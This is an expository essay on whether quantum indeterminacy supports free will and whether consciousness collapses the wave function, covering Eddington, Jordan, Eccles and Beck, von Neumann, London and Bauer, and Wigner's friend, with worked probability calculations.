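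In a 1932 address, Eddington imagined a smoker struggling on 31 December over whether to give up his pipe. If physics already determines whether he will smoke it on 1 January, it also determines the outcome of his struggle. Quantum theory removed this obstacle to free will, and Eddington added that the mind could hardly be more mechanistic than the atom. This last point is weak because a clock is much more regular than its atoms.

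Eddington took the problem of size more seriously. In *New Pathways in Science* (1935), he guessed that the smallest piece of brain in which a decision starts to have physical effects contains many billions of atoms. In ordinary matter, the indeterminacy of an object that large is tiny. If ten billion carbon atoms move together and their position is uncertain by a millionth of a millimetre, the minimum spread in their velocity is only about a quarter of a millionth of a millimetre per second. Eddington had suggested in 1928 that the mind would therefore have to alter the odds for large groups of atoms at once. In 1935 he wrote that the door to freedom stood open, but that "only a chink of daylight appears".

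Susan Stebbing, who criticized Eddington's two tables in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), attacked this argument in the same book. As The Information Philosopher summarizes her reply, a "free electron", meaning one not bound to an atom, has nothing to do with human freedom. Stebbing thought that people who want freedom want their own deliberation to contribute to what they do. An uncaused jump in the brain would not give them that.

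Two years later Eddington stated the problem himself in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*: "There is no half-way house between random and correlated behavior." If the atoms in the relevant tiny region of the brain behave at random, the result is due to chance, not the will. If the will makes them act together, they violate an assumption physicists make when calculating the uncertainty, so the calculation does not apply. He still believed that volition starts somewhere in the brain, but he no longer expected the uncertainty relation to allow for it.

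### Amplifiers

In 1931 Arthur Compton, an American who had shared the 1927 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed a way round the problem of size. He imagined an amplifier connecting a detector of single particles of light to a stick of dynamite, so that one unpredictable atomic event determines whether the dynamite explodes. Vassar College's *November 15, 1931* (1931) records that he lectured that November on "Are Men's Actions Determined by Physical Laws". A profile in Time reported that Compton, a Baptist deacon, saw the uncertainty principle as evidence that man is a free agent responsible to his Creator.

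The dynamite shows that atomic chance can have large effects, but nobody would say that it chooses when to explode. To get from chance to choice, Compton made a further assumption. In an essay from the 1950s, he wrote that physical conditions leave a range of possible events, and that a person who chooses adds something those conditions do not supply. In his account, only she knows that she has done so, and an outside observer sees only events that obey physical law.

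Pascual Jordan, who had worked with Born and Heisenberg on the first full version of quantum mechanics, proposed in *Die Naturwissenschaften* in November 1932 that living things are amplifiers. He thought that most of an organism consists of large structures that behave predictably, but that it also has control centres so small that single atomic events matter in them. In his theory, the rest of the body magnifies these events, much as a Geiger counter turns one particle into an audible click.

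Jordan's best evidence came from experiments in which biologists exposed organisms to X-rays. They concluded that most of the packets of energy an organism absorbed had no noticeable effect, but that a hit in a sensitive region could kill it or cause a mutation. This suggests that atomic events can have large effects on a living thing, but those effects are mostly injuries. The botanist Erwin Bünning objected that organisms survive by responding reliably to their surroundings, and that mutations are harmful exceptions. In a 1937 lecture, Bohr, whom Jordan regarded as his inspiration, rejected the comparison of organisms with amplifiers.

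Jordan's conclusions about the will became bolder over the years. López-Corredoira (2016), in *Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences*, quotes two of his books in translation. In the 1944 book, Jordan admitted that a critic might see little gain in replacing a machine with "a statistically functioning dice cup". He claimed only that the machine theory of organisms, with its denial of free will, could hardly survive the new physics. In the 1955 book, he wrote that science could no longer "forbid the soul or the will to intervene" in the movements of the body's atoms. A dice cup has no more will than a machine, so the earlier concession undermines the later claim.

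### The reply from Vienna

In 1934 Jordan put his case in *Erkenntnis*, the journal of the logical empiricists, who wanted to rid science of untestable metaphysics. He agreed with them that science should confine itself to what people can observe, but they criticized his article. *Dr. Marij van Strien*, the Institute Vienna Circle's page about a historian of the dispute, describes their criticism as harsh and notes that his theory had National Socialist overtones. Jordan had joined the Nazi party, which several of his critics would soon flee, but their objections do not depend on his politics.

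The philosopher Edgar Zilsel accused Jordan, in the title of his reply, of trying to use quantum mechanics to rescue vitalism, the doctrine that living things follow a principle of their own that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, also responded with *Ergänzende Bemerkungen über P. Jordan's Versuch einer quantentheoretischen Deutung der Lebenserscheinungen* (1935), a three-page note on Jordan's attempt at a quantum account of life.

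Schlick had argued since 1930 that free will does not require a gap in the laws of nature. A law, on his view, describes what happens and does not force anyone to do anything. A person acts freely when she acts on her own desires and no threat or locked door stops her. He even thought that responsibility requires causes, because praise and punishment work by influencing people's motives. Philosophers call this position compatibilism. If it is right, Jordan did not need to find a gap in the laws of nature to defend free will.

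Philipp Frank, then in Prague, made the most damaging point in *Jordan und der radikale Positivismus*. He declined to judge whether quantum mechanics already applies to biological problems. Even if Jordan was right that it does, Frank argued, this would only show once more that biology reduces to physics. La Mettrie had believed the same when he called man a machine in the eighteenth century, and biologists always use the physics of their time. Jordan agreed that quantum theory does not imply an autonomous or purposive biology, but he hinted that the prospects for one had improved. Frank could not see how to state that hint in terms of observations.

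Frank was writing about life in general, but his argument also applies to the will. If atomic events in Jordan's control centres steer a person, physics determines the probabilities of her actions, and she is still a machine, although one that works partly by chance.

### A mind at the synapse

Eddington and Jordan did not explain clearly how a will would act on an atom. The question is hard for dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, because a mind that moves matter seems to add energy or momentum from nowhere. Esfeld (2000), in *Is Quantum Indeterminism Relevant to Free Will?*, recalls Descartes's attempt to avoid this problem. On a common reading, Descartes held that the mind changes only the direction in which fluids in the nerves move, not the amount of motion. This solution failed when physicists found that conservation of momentum applies to direction as well as amount.

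Quantum theory appears to offer what Descartes wanted, a way for the mind to affect matter without pushing it. Two outcomes of an atomic event can have the same energy and momentum, so the mind would only need to settle which one happens. John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on how nerve cells signal to each other, took this idea from the physicist Henry Margenau. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, he compared the action of the mind to a quantum probability field, which has neither mass nor energy.

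Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck turned the comparison into a mechanism in 1992. It has four stages.

1. A nerve impulse reaches a synapse, the junction where one cell can pass a signal to the next by releasing a chemical transmitter.
2. The impulse often releases nothing. *The beta-neurexin/neuroligin-1 interneuronal intrasynaptic adhesion is essential for quantum brain dynamics* cites measurements from 1990 on single cells of the hippocampus, which put the probability of release well below one.
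3. Beck proposed that release depends on an electron that has to tunnel, which means crossing an energy barrier that it could not cross under Newton's laws. The Born rule gives the probability that it does.
4. An intention raises this probability for a moment at many synapses at once, and the arm goes up.

Only the last stage involves the mind. Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes the claim that volition works "by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", the technical name for the release of neurotransmitter.

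The low probability of neurotransmitter release is well established, but it is poor evidence for tunnelling. The thermal motion of ions near the synapse also makes release random, and researchers had modelled it that way in the 1980s. How long a quantum state could last in warm tissue is a separate problem. Eccles's proposal also required intentions to act together on hundreds of thousands of synapses, and Esfeld points out that brain research had not established any such coupling.

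### What happens to the odds

Suppose that Beck was right about tunnelling, and that an impulse at some synapse has a 0.36 probability of releasing transmitter, the same as the electron's probability of giving "down" in the first section. The Born rule then predicts about 360 releases in 1,000 impulses. The standard deviation, which measures the chance variation around that number, is √(1,000 × 0.36 × 0.64), or about 15, so any count between 330 and 390 would be unsurprising.

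If a mind raised the probability from 0.36 to 0.50 whenever its owner wanted to lift her arm, 1,000 such impulses would give about 500 releases. This is 140 more than the rule predicts, or about nine times the usual variation, and the probability of getting so many by chance is less than one in a billion billion. A smaller effect would take longer to detect. If the mind raised the probability only to 0.37, the effect would be indistinguishable from chance variation after 1,000 impulses, but after 100,000 there would be about 1,000 extra releases, compared with a usual variation of about 150.

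The inference from indeterminacy to free will therefore faces a dilemma. If the releases follow the Born rule, their total is what it would have been without a mind, and each one happens by chance. If the mind shifts the total, the Born rule is false in brains, and the proposal replaces part of quantum theory instead of using it to explain free will. Eccles accepted this, and wrote in 1994 that his mechanism "clearly lies beyond ordinary quantum mechanics".

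Schrödinger had seen the same problem in *Indeterminism and Free Will* (1936), a short article in *Nature*. He supposed that the uncertainty principle governs whether he smokes a cigarette before breakfast, with odds of 30 to 70. If he can "invalidate by firmness" these statistics, his will can override the laws of nature. If he cannot, he asked, why should he feel responsible for how often he gives in?

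A shift in the odds would also have effects outside the brain. Take the entangled pair from the first section, whose particles always match when both meet a vertical magnet and give "down" 36% of the time. If someone could make her particle give "down" half the time by willing it, and the results still matched, a colleague on another continent would also see "down" half the time. He could tell from 1,000 of his particles whether she had been trying, so she could send him a message faster than light. Eccles never claimed such a power over particles outside the brain, but the example shows that the Born rule can't be adjusted without disturbing the rest of physics. Henry Stapp, a physicist who also wanted the mind to act on the brain, avoided this problem by giving the mind control over when measurements happen instead of over their odds.

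None of this proves Eccles wrong. Nobody has counted releases in a living brain and compared the total with a calculated Born probability, and future evidence might conceivably show that the rule fails there. Esfeld mainly objects to the order of the reasoning: Eccles started from the belief that a non-physical mind moves the body, turned to quantum theory because it seemed to allow for one, and then had to amend the theory's probabilities to fit. A prior belief in dualism does not justify such an amendment, though observations could.

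### Choosing without changing the odds

Some defenders think the dilemma misdescribes what the mind does. Summhammer (2024), in *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, argues that the mind picks one of the outcomes that could have happened anyway, rather than altering a probability, which would require a change in the forces at work. Similarly, a uranium atom with an average lifetime of billions of years may decay within the next hour without any change in the laws of physics.

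Summhammer, a physicist in Vienna, applies this to the ions (charged atoms) in a nerve cell. When an ion collides with a water molecule, the pair goes into a superposition of many directions of travel, each of which conserves energy and momentum. If the mind keeps selecting the directions it wants, about 1,800 ions crossing the membrane would raise the voltage along a stretch 0.004 millimetres long from −70 to −55 millivolts, enough to make the cell fire.

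Picking outcomes is clearly different from changing probabilities in a single event, but the distinction doesn't affect the count over many events, because 500 releases in 1,000 are equally far from the expected 360 under either description. Summhammer accepts this. In one version of his model, 3,800 of 30,400 charged particles drift the same way, and he puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻⁴⁰⁴. He concedes that this would violate the second law of thermodynamics, the statistical law that disorder does not decrease in an isolated system. His model therefore keeps the conservation laws but departs enormously from the expected statistics.

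He also raises an awkward objection to his own view. If a non-physical mind can steer ions in a nerve cell, it should also be able to steer the air molecules around a sweet and float it into the mouth. He replies that the mind probably acts close to where the brain represents the sweet. He suggests testing this by placing a tiny capsule of salt solution beside a suitable nerve cell and looking for voltages too large to be accidental. The experiment would be very difficult, but it is more than Compton or Jordan offered.

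*All-Possible-Worlds* (2017) goes further by restricting the Born rule to things without a purpose. On this view, the rule holds for a sleeping brain but not for one composing an article. The restriction avoids the dilemma by accepting that quantum theory fails for deliberate action. But the restriction also implies a measurable difference between sleeping and waking brains, which nobody has found.

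Another possible reply, suggested by Compton's later view, is that the mind settles every outcome but keeps the total at 36%. No observation could count against this, since the statistics would be normal. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has objected that it requires a wild coincidence. A woman might decide on 1,000 occasions, for good reasons, whether to lift her arm. Her reasons concern buses, friends and high shelves, and there is no obvious reason why her decisions should add up to the number that physicists calculate from an electron and a barrier. A defender can answer that her character and reasons are already present in the state of her brain and help to set the odds. This removes the coincidence, but then the brain accounts for the odds, and it is hard to say what the mind adds.

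### Necessary but not sufficient

The better modern defenders claim only that freedom requires indeterminism. López-Corredoira, who rejects free will, accepts this requirement but identifies the mistake in the cruder argument, which treats indeterminism as enough for freedom. Even if determinism would rule out freedom, it does not follow that anyone is free if determinism is false. His example is a robot that acts according to laws of chance, which is no freer than one with a fixed program.

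Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that free will requires indeterminism in 1983. If determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before her birth. Neither of these is up to her, so what follows from them isn't either. Compatibilists such as Schlick deny the last step. For anyone who accepts it, a physics that leaves some events undetermined removes one obstacle to freedom, as Eddington said in 1928.

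Quantum indeterminacy would remove determinism as an obstacle to free will, but it would leave another, the lack of control. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, assume that people act freely only if they control what they do. Suppose the laws of physics give someone a 40% chance of typing one sentence and a 60% chance of typing another. The future is open, but the typist has no more control over probabilistic laws than over deterministic ones.

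Robert Kane, a leading defender of indeterminist free will, tried to explain how an undetermined choice could still be under a person's control. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to a meeting sees an assault in an alley and is torn between stopping and going on. Kane supposed that this conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, so that her decision is not fixed in advance. But she has reasons for both choices and is trying to make each of them, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do and can take responsibility for it. This is a serious reply to the objection that an undetermined choice must be a mere twitch. It is less convincing as an explanation of why she makes one choice rather than the other, because an exact double with the same reasons and efforts might have chosen differently.

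The Information Philosopher prefers a two-stage model, which it finds in William James and Henri Poincaré. Chance first brings various options to mind, and the person then chooses among them according to her character and reasons. Because chance does not make the choice, the objection that the choice is random is much weaker. But the model hardly needs quantum theory, since ordinary unpredictable noise, like that in a coin toss, would supply just as many options.

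### The deterministic alternative

All these defences assume that atomic events really are undetermined, but quantum theory also has a deterministic version, which Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm completed in 1952. Physicists in the 1930s often treated indeterminism as settled. *Freedom versus Law* claimed that after 1927 no physicist could still accept Pierre-Simon Laplace's thesis that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future.

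In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the result of a spin test depends on exactly where the electron is when it enters the magnet. In a large batch, 64% of the electrons start from positions that lead to "up", so the theory reproduces the Born rule. Allori and Bricmont explain that an experimenter could predict a single result only by knowing the electron's position more precisely than the wave function allows, and that her instruments are subject to the same limit. The results are therefore unpredictable to everyone, even though they are fully determined.

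The weather illustrates the difference between unpredictability and indeterminism. In classical physics, a tiny change in the air today can decide whether there is a storm next month, so forecasts fail even though the laws are deterministic. Likewise, the unpredictability of an electron does not by itself show that the future is undetermined. In the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, the basic law is also deterministic.

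Allori and Bricmont regard the de Broglie–Bohm theory as the best account of quantum phenomena, which is a minority view, but the challenge to the free-will argument doesn't depend on their being right. The argument starts from the premise that nothing fixes in advance how a single atomic event will turn out. That premise holds in only some interpretations of quantum theory, and ordinary experiments cannot show which interpretation is correct.

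## From measurement to a mind that collapses the wave function

Eccles proposed that the mind changes the odds of events in the brain, whereas the consciousness-collapse view leaves the odds unchanged. On this view, the electron from the first section still gives "up" with probability 0.64, whatever the observer wishes. Consciousness only causes a result to occur, because under the Schrödinger equation alone both terms of the superposition would remain for ever.

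The argument that a mind collapses the wave function is the strongest argument from quantum theory to the mind, because it starts from a real gap in the theory, the measurement problem. Eugene Wigner set it out in 1961. Most of the founders of quantum mechanics rejected the idea, and it is doubtful that the mathematician John von Neumann held it, although people often credit it to them.

### What the founders said about the observer

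Heisenberg recalled Bohr insisting in 1927 that it made no difference whether the observer was "a man, an animal, or a piece of apparatus" (quoted in Marin, *'Mysticism' in quantum mechanics*, 2009). Heisenberg wrote this down long afterwards, so the wording may not be exact, but it agrees with what Bohr published. In *Discussions with Einstein on Epistemological Problems in Atomic Physics* (1949), Bohr advised physicists to use the word "phenomenon" only for an observation together with an account of the whole apparatus. His example of an observation was an electron arriving at a photographic plate. In a 1954 lecture, reprinted in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge* (1958), he said that the new physics did not change "our position as detached observers of nature".

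Bohr invited some of the confusion, because he liked to compare physics with psychology. In 1938 he said that a person who analyses her own emotion hardly has it any longer, much as an experiment that fixes an electron's position rules out one that fixes its momentum. He added that he did not mean to suggest "any closer relation between atomic physics and psychology". He also liked to say that people are both actors and spectators in the drama of existence. He knew that such remarks gave an impression of mysticism, and he tried to correct it at a 1936 congress in Copenhagen, by his own account with little success.

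Heisenberg's version is even easier to misread, because it describes two events where most readers expect one. In *Physics and Philosophy*, he wrote that the change from the possible to the actual takes place when the object interacts with the measuring device, and that it concerns "the physical, not the psychical act of observation". But he also wrote that the wave function jumps only when someone registers the result, since it partly represents what that person knows. In our example, the pointer settles on "up" when the electron reaches the instrument, and the physicist replaces the old state with |up⟩ when she reads the dial. Quoting only his remark about registering the result can make him seem to agree with Wigner.

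Marin argues that Wolfgang Pauli originated the idea of giving consciousness a physical role. Pauli did have mystical interests. He admired Schopenhauer, and Heisenberg recalled that in 1927 Pauli hoped to reconcile the scientific idea of objects independent of observation with the Eastern idea of a pure subject of knowledge. In a 1954 letter to Max Born, Pauli called a particle's appearance at a definite place a "creation" outside the laws of nature, but he said in the same sentence that the observer cannot influence it. An event that neither laws nor observers control looks more like pure chance than an act of mind, so the letter gives Marin's thesis little support.

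Pascual Jordan went further, writing in the early 1930s that "we ourselves produce the results of measurements". By 1949 he had changed his mind and held that the "observation" in von Neumann's theory is a purely physical process.

Einstein aimed his charge of mysticism at Bohr. In 1928 he called the view of Bohr and Heisenberg a "tranquilizing philosophy" or religion, a soft pillow for the believer. In a later letter he discussed Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat shut in a box with a poison that an atomic decay may release, and described Bohr as the mystic who forbids anyone to ask whether the cat is alive before somebody looks. Marin takes this to mean that Einstein thought Bohr had brought mind or spirit into physics. But in the letter Einstein objects to Bohr forbidding the question, which is different from claiming that looking at the cat determines whether it is alive.

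Schrödinger thought that Jordan and Einstein were both wrong to treat instruments as a substitute for human observers. He wrote in *Mind and Matter* that an observer's senses must be involved eventually, because we learn nothing from even the most careful record until someone inspects it. This is true, but it doesn't imply that the mercury in an unread thermometer has no definite height.

### Von Neumann's chain

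Von Neumann's *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932) contained the first formal model of measurement in which quantum laws govern the instrument as well as the thing measured, as Laudisa explains in *Bohr and von Neumann on the universality of quantum mechanics*. Von Neumann admitted that how collapse happens "remains unexplained for the present", and spent the last chapter on how collapse fits with the Schrödinger equation.

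Heisenberg had already noticed the difficulty in his 1929 lectures. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Werner Heisenberg Quotes on Observation*, he pointed out that a physicist who treats the measuring device as part of the quantum system must then observe the device. She would next have to include her own eyes, and so on until the system is the whole universe, at which point "physics has vanished".

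The chain for our electron starts with the state from the first section:

0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩

Light from the dial enters the physicist's eye, which responds to whatever the pointer shows:

0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩|eye: up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩|eye: down⟩

A signal then reaches her brain:

0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩|eye: up⟩|brain: up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩|eye: down⟩|brain: down⟩

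Both terms remain, so to get a single result she has to stop using the Schrödinger equation at some point and apply collapse. Von Neumann proved that the predictions do not depend on which point she chooses.

This holds for the result itself because the first term has the weight 0.8 at every link, so "up" keeps its probability of 0.64.

A later sideways test of the electron is a harder case. If collapse happened at the start, the electrons are now an ordinary mixed batch, and 50% of them go right. If collapse has not happened yet, one might expect interference to bring back the 98% of the first section. That figure came from adding the weights before squaring them:

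(0.8 + 0.6)²/2 = (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98

The 0.96 is the interference term. But once the electron has met the instrument, the part of the joint state that goes with "right" is

(0.8 |reads up⟩ + 0.6 |reads down⟩)/√2

The two weights now belong to different pointer readings, so the rule squares them separately instead of adding them first. This gives (0.64 + 0.36)/2, or 50%. The physicist gets the same answer whether she puts the boundary before the instrument or behind her eyes.

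The theorem shows that the two rules are consistent. As long as the instrument reliably tells the two spins apart, the physicist can put the boundary at any link without changing her predictions for the readings or for later tests of the electron.

Von Neumann's argument lets the physicist apply collapse after any given physical link in the measurement chain, but it does not follow that collapse must come after all of them. Similarly, if a surveyor gets the same total area for two adjoining fields wherever she draws the line between them, it does not follow that the line runs along the far hedge. Max Jammer, a historian of physics, made this logical mistake on von Neumann's behalf in 1974. He reasoned that because the boundary can go as deep into the observer's body as one likes, collapses "can only occur in his consciousness".

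The theorem also allows collapse to leave a detectable trace in the electron and the instrument taken together. Suppose that someone could test whether the pair is in exactly the state 0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩. If nothing has collapsed, every pair passes. If collapse has happened at the instrument, 64% of the pairs are in the state |up⟩|reads up⟩, which passes with probability 0.64, and 36% are in the state |down⟩|reads down⟩, which passes with probability 0.36. Only 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, of all pairs then pass. For a dial that a person can read, the test would require control of practically every atom in it, and nobody can do that. But the philosophers Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, are right that experiments could in principle distinguish different places for collapse.

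### What von Neumann thought

According to Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, von Neumann's 1932 book discusses consciousness on only four of its 445 pages. Von Neumann wrote there that subjective perception cannot be reduced to the physical environment. He also relied on a principle of psychophysical parallelism, which requires every part of a perception to have a matching process in the physical world. This principle allows the boundary between observer and observed system to move into the brain, but it does not address whether perception acts on matter. He also remarked that we only ever learn from experience that an observer has made an observation, which is a point about evidence.

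Later writers nonetheless found a theory of collapse in these pages. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony observed early in a 1963 article that von Neumann says almost nothing about the observer's consciousness, yet at the end he attributed to von Neumann, and rejected, the view that the mind can reduce superpositions.

Laudisa thinks that von Neumann was agnostic about whether collapse is a physical event. Laudisa asks how the placement of the boundary can be arbitrary if something really collapses. This is a good question, but it isn't decisive, because a collapse might have a definite place that ordinary measurements cannot reveal. Chalmers and McQueen conclude more modestly that von Neumann seems neutral on whether instruments or conscious observers trigger collapse, and the text supports this conclusion.

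In his orthodox 1951 textbook, published a year before his own deterministic theory, David Bohm agreed that one can move the boundary but drew the opposite lesson. When someone studies an object through a photograph, he wrote, one may count the camera and the plate as part of the observer or as part of the thing observed, or put the boundary at the observer's retina. He considered how far into the brain it could go "completely irrelevant" to the theory of measurement, because physicists can stop as soon as they reach a stage that classical physics describes.

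### London and Bauer on introspection

Fritz London, a German physicist with a doctorate in philosophy, and Edmond Bauer, a French colleague, were the first authors to give consciousness an explicit part in measurement. In 1939 they published a short book in Paris on the theory of observation. They complained in the preface that physicists are "to some extent sleepwalkers" who avoid questions of principle.

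London and Bauer applied the Schrödinger equation to an object, a measuring device and an observer. From the outside, all three are then in one entangled state:

0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩|sees up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩|sees down⟩

Things look completely different to the observer. She has what they called a "characteristic faculty of introspection", the ability to keep track of her own state from moment to moment. Because she knows that she sees "up", she has the right to break the chain and assign the electron the state |up⟩. They wrote of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer" in this step and said that nobody would ever obtain a new wave function without her intervention.

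Most readers took this to mean that consciousness physically collapses the state. *Quantum Mechanics and Perspectivalism* (2018) still reads London and Bauer as clearly giving the mind a part in producing a definite result, and objects that they brought it in only for this, as a *deus ex machina*. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature* (2026) notes that they also built their discussion around von Neumann's two rules, and gives this as one reason why people have mistaken their book for a simplified summary of von Neumann's.

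The philosopher Steven French has argued for more than twenty years that the causal reading is wrong. London knew the work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Phenomenologists start with the relation between mind and world, rather than with two separate things that act on each other, and hold that subject and object become distinct only when someone reflects on that relation. French takes "introspection" to be this act of reflection. The observer notices that she is someone who sees "up", and in doing so she treats the electron's spin as an objective fact. According to the summary of his view in *Consciência e mecânica quântica* (2022), introspection has to recognize the collapse but does not have to cause it.

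The entangled state of all three systems is good evidence for French's reading. If the observer's consciousness had physically removed one term, an outsider who kept using both would be mistaken, but London and Bauer treated the outsider's description as correct. They also held that the observer *attributes* the new wave function to the object, and denied that any mysterious interaction between the object and the apparatus produces it. Pienaar (2025), in *French on London and Bauer, and QBism*, finds French convincing on what London and Bauer meant.

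The reading makes London and Bauer's account more sensible but less of a solution. If the outside description is still correct, it contains a term in which the observer sees "down", and reflection does not explain why she finds herself seeing "up". According to Pienaar, French has to assign one state to an "internal" perspective and another to an "external" one to avoid a contradiction, and this brings back the division between mind and world that phenomenology was supposed to do without. QBists avoid the contradiction by denying that an observer can assign a quantum state to herself.

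### Wigner's friend

Wigner's "Remarks on the mind-body question" appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, edited by the statistician I. J. Good. Mackintosh (2019), in *Wigner's friend in context*, thinks too few people know that the essay came from a book subtitled "An anthology of partly-baked ideas". Wigner won the Nobel Prize in 1963, two years after the essay came out, so Quantum Frontiers' *I know I am but what are you?* is wrong to suggest that a recent Nobel emboldened him to write it.

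Wigner had known von Neumann since their schooldays in Budapest. He cited the 1932 book for the point that physicists can shift the dividing line between observer and object but cannot get rid of it. As Laudisa points out, he did not say that von Neumann believed in collapse by consciousness. (An omission like that is weak evidence about what von Neumann believed, but it does mean that readers cannot use the essay to prove the opposite.)

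Wigner opens the essay by claiming that quantum mechanics provides only "probability connections between subsequent impressions" of the consciousness. On this view, the wave function is a convenient summary of past impressions that people use to predict later ones. QBists later took up this part of his thinking.

Then he introduced the friend. In his version she watches for a flash of light, but the electron will do just as well. She is alone in a laboratory with the electron and the instrument, and Wigner waits outside. She reads the dial. Wigner has learned nothing yet, so he uses the Schrödinger equation and gets the same state as London and Bauer:

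0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩|friend sees up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩|friend sees down⟩

He goes in and asks what she saw. With probability 0.64 she answers "up", and he replaces the superposition with the first term. Wigner accepted that this procedure is consistent, as long as he always treats himself as the final observer.

But he can also ask her what she had seen *before* he came in. She will say she has already told him that she saw "up". The matter was settled in her mind before he opened the door, so the state was one term or the other all along, and the superposition was wrong. Wigner thought keeping the superposition was absurd, because it would put his friend in a state of "suspended animation" until somebody questioned her. In a passage that Laussy quotes in *Wigner61a*, he wrote that denying a friend's consciousness to this extent is "an unnatural attitude, approaching solipsism", and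 that few people would go along with it in their hearts.

Next, Wigner replaced the friend with a single atom that can either absorb the light or not. The superposition is then the correct description, and an experiment on the atom and the light together can confirm it. Because he took that description to be wrong for the friend, he concluded that a conscious being must have a different role in quantum mechanics from a lifeless measuring device. He also concluded that the equation of motion stops being linear when conscious beings are involved, since a linear equation would keep both weights, 0.8 and 0.6, instead of reducing them to one.

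### Which premises come from physics

Written out in full, the argument has seven steps.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. The Schrödinger equation applies to everything in the laboratory, including the friend's body, until something collapses the state. | The equation is quantum theory. Applying it to a person is an extrapolation from things the size of molecules. |
| 2. So if nothing has collapsed the state by the time she has read the dial, the laboratory is in the superposition. | Follows from step 1 |
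| 3. The quantum state describes the friend herself and leaves out no fact about what she sees. | **Not part of quantum theory** |
| 4. She has a single, definite experience before Wigner asks about it. | **Not part of quantum theory** |
| 5. So the state has collapsed by the time she has that experience. | Follows from steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6. Nothing in the laboratory except her consciousness could have collapsed it. | **Not part of quantum theory** |
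| 7. So her consciousness collapsed it. | Follows from steps 5 and 6 |

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each of the main interpretations does. Step 3 is false in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, where the particles' positions determine what the friend sees. Step 4 is false in many worlds, where each result is seen by a different successor of the friend. Step 6 is false in physical-collapse theories, where the state has already collapsed at the pointer before she looks.

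Wigner's assumption that the state describes the friend herself fits badly with his opening account, in which the wave function summarizes the impressions of whoever uses it. On that account, the superposition is Wigner's summary. His friend has had impressions from the laboratory that he has not yet had, so they can use different states without contradicting each other. A contradiction appears only if the state describes what is going on inside the laboratory. Wigner needs that second meaning to get a physical collapse, but his opening account does not provide it.

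The least secure assumption is that only consciousness could have caused the collapse. The comparison with the atom shows at most that some difference between an atom and a person matters. A person is conscious, but she is also warm, contains roughly 10²⁷ atoms, and constantly exchanges heat and light with her surroundings. To single out consciousness, Wigner would have needed to compare his friend with something that differed only in lacking it, such as an unconscious machine as large and complicated as she is. He also had no evidence that the instrument on the bench stays in a superposition until she looks at it.

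Chalmers and McQueen, who explore the view without endorsing it, list several reasons for picking consciousness. Physicists who believe in collapse need to say which interactions count as measurements. Any cutoff in size or number of atoms seems arbitrary, but there may be a sharp difference between having experiences and having none. The observations the theory has to account for are also conscious, and they always have definite results. Finally, the view would give consciousness a role in the physical world, which philosophers have found hard to explain in any other way. These are reasons to find the hypothesis attractive, but none of them is a result of quantum theory.

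Wigner's second argument hardly involves quantum mechanics. He noted that the body affects the mind, and that physicists know of no case in which one thing acts on another without being affected in return. He concluded that the mind should affect the body too. This assumes that the mind and the body are different things. If a sensation is itself a brain process, the reaction he was looking for is one part of the brain acting on another.

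Wigner also asked how his proposal could be tested, and found only two approaches. One was to watch infants for signs of awakening consciousness. The other was to look for phenomena in which consciousness modifies the usual laws of physics, and an editor's footnote proposed the name "psycho-electric cell" for a device that would show them. Wigner ended by saying that his predecessors' ideas on the subject had turned out either wrong or unprovable, and that he would not be greatly surprised if his own did too. He later gave up the proposal, but physicists and philosophers have since proved new theorems based on his "Wigner's friend" thought experiment.

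## Objections to collapse by consciousness and what survives them

In his 1961 essay, Wigner suggested that consciousness might collapse the wave function and said that it had not been possible to state the laws of quantum mechanics consistently "without reference to the consciousness" (quoted in Freire 2005, *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics*). But Bohm had published a deterministic theory in 1952, and Hugh Everett had published the first version of many worlds in 1957. Both theories account for the same experiments as the textbook theory without referring to consciousness.

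Wigner's proposal is still a possible interpretation, one among several. Chalmers and McQueen point out that if having rivals were enough to rule out an interpretation, all of them would be ruled out. They are right, but popular writers usually cite Wigner for the claim that physics *requires* a conscious observer, and the existence of rival interpretations without that requirement does refute that claim.

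The fact that people always find instruments showing a definite reading does not refute Wigner's view. Some critics have argued that it plainly shows instruments collapsing the wave function by themselves, but nobody finds a reading without looking, and on Wigner's view looking makes the reading definite.

Léon Rosenfeld, once Bohr's assistant, led the opposition to Wigner in the 1960s. He and Bohr held that physicists have to describe instruments in classical terms because they could not otherwise tell one another what they had found. Described this way, no dial is ever in a superposition, so a mind has nothing to collapse. Wigner, like von Neumann, answered that an instrument is a collection of atoms, so quantum theory should apply to it. Wigner's answer seems stronger, but it shows only that there is a measurement problem. Freire adds that the two men were far apart politically. Rosenfeld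 was a Marxist who disliked idealism even in Heisenberg, while Wigner was a conservative Republican who wrote in August 1961 that he was unaware of any politics in the debate.

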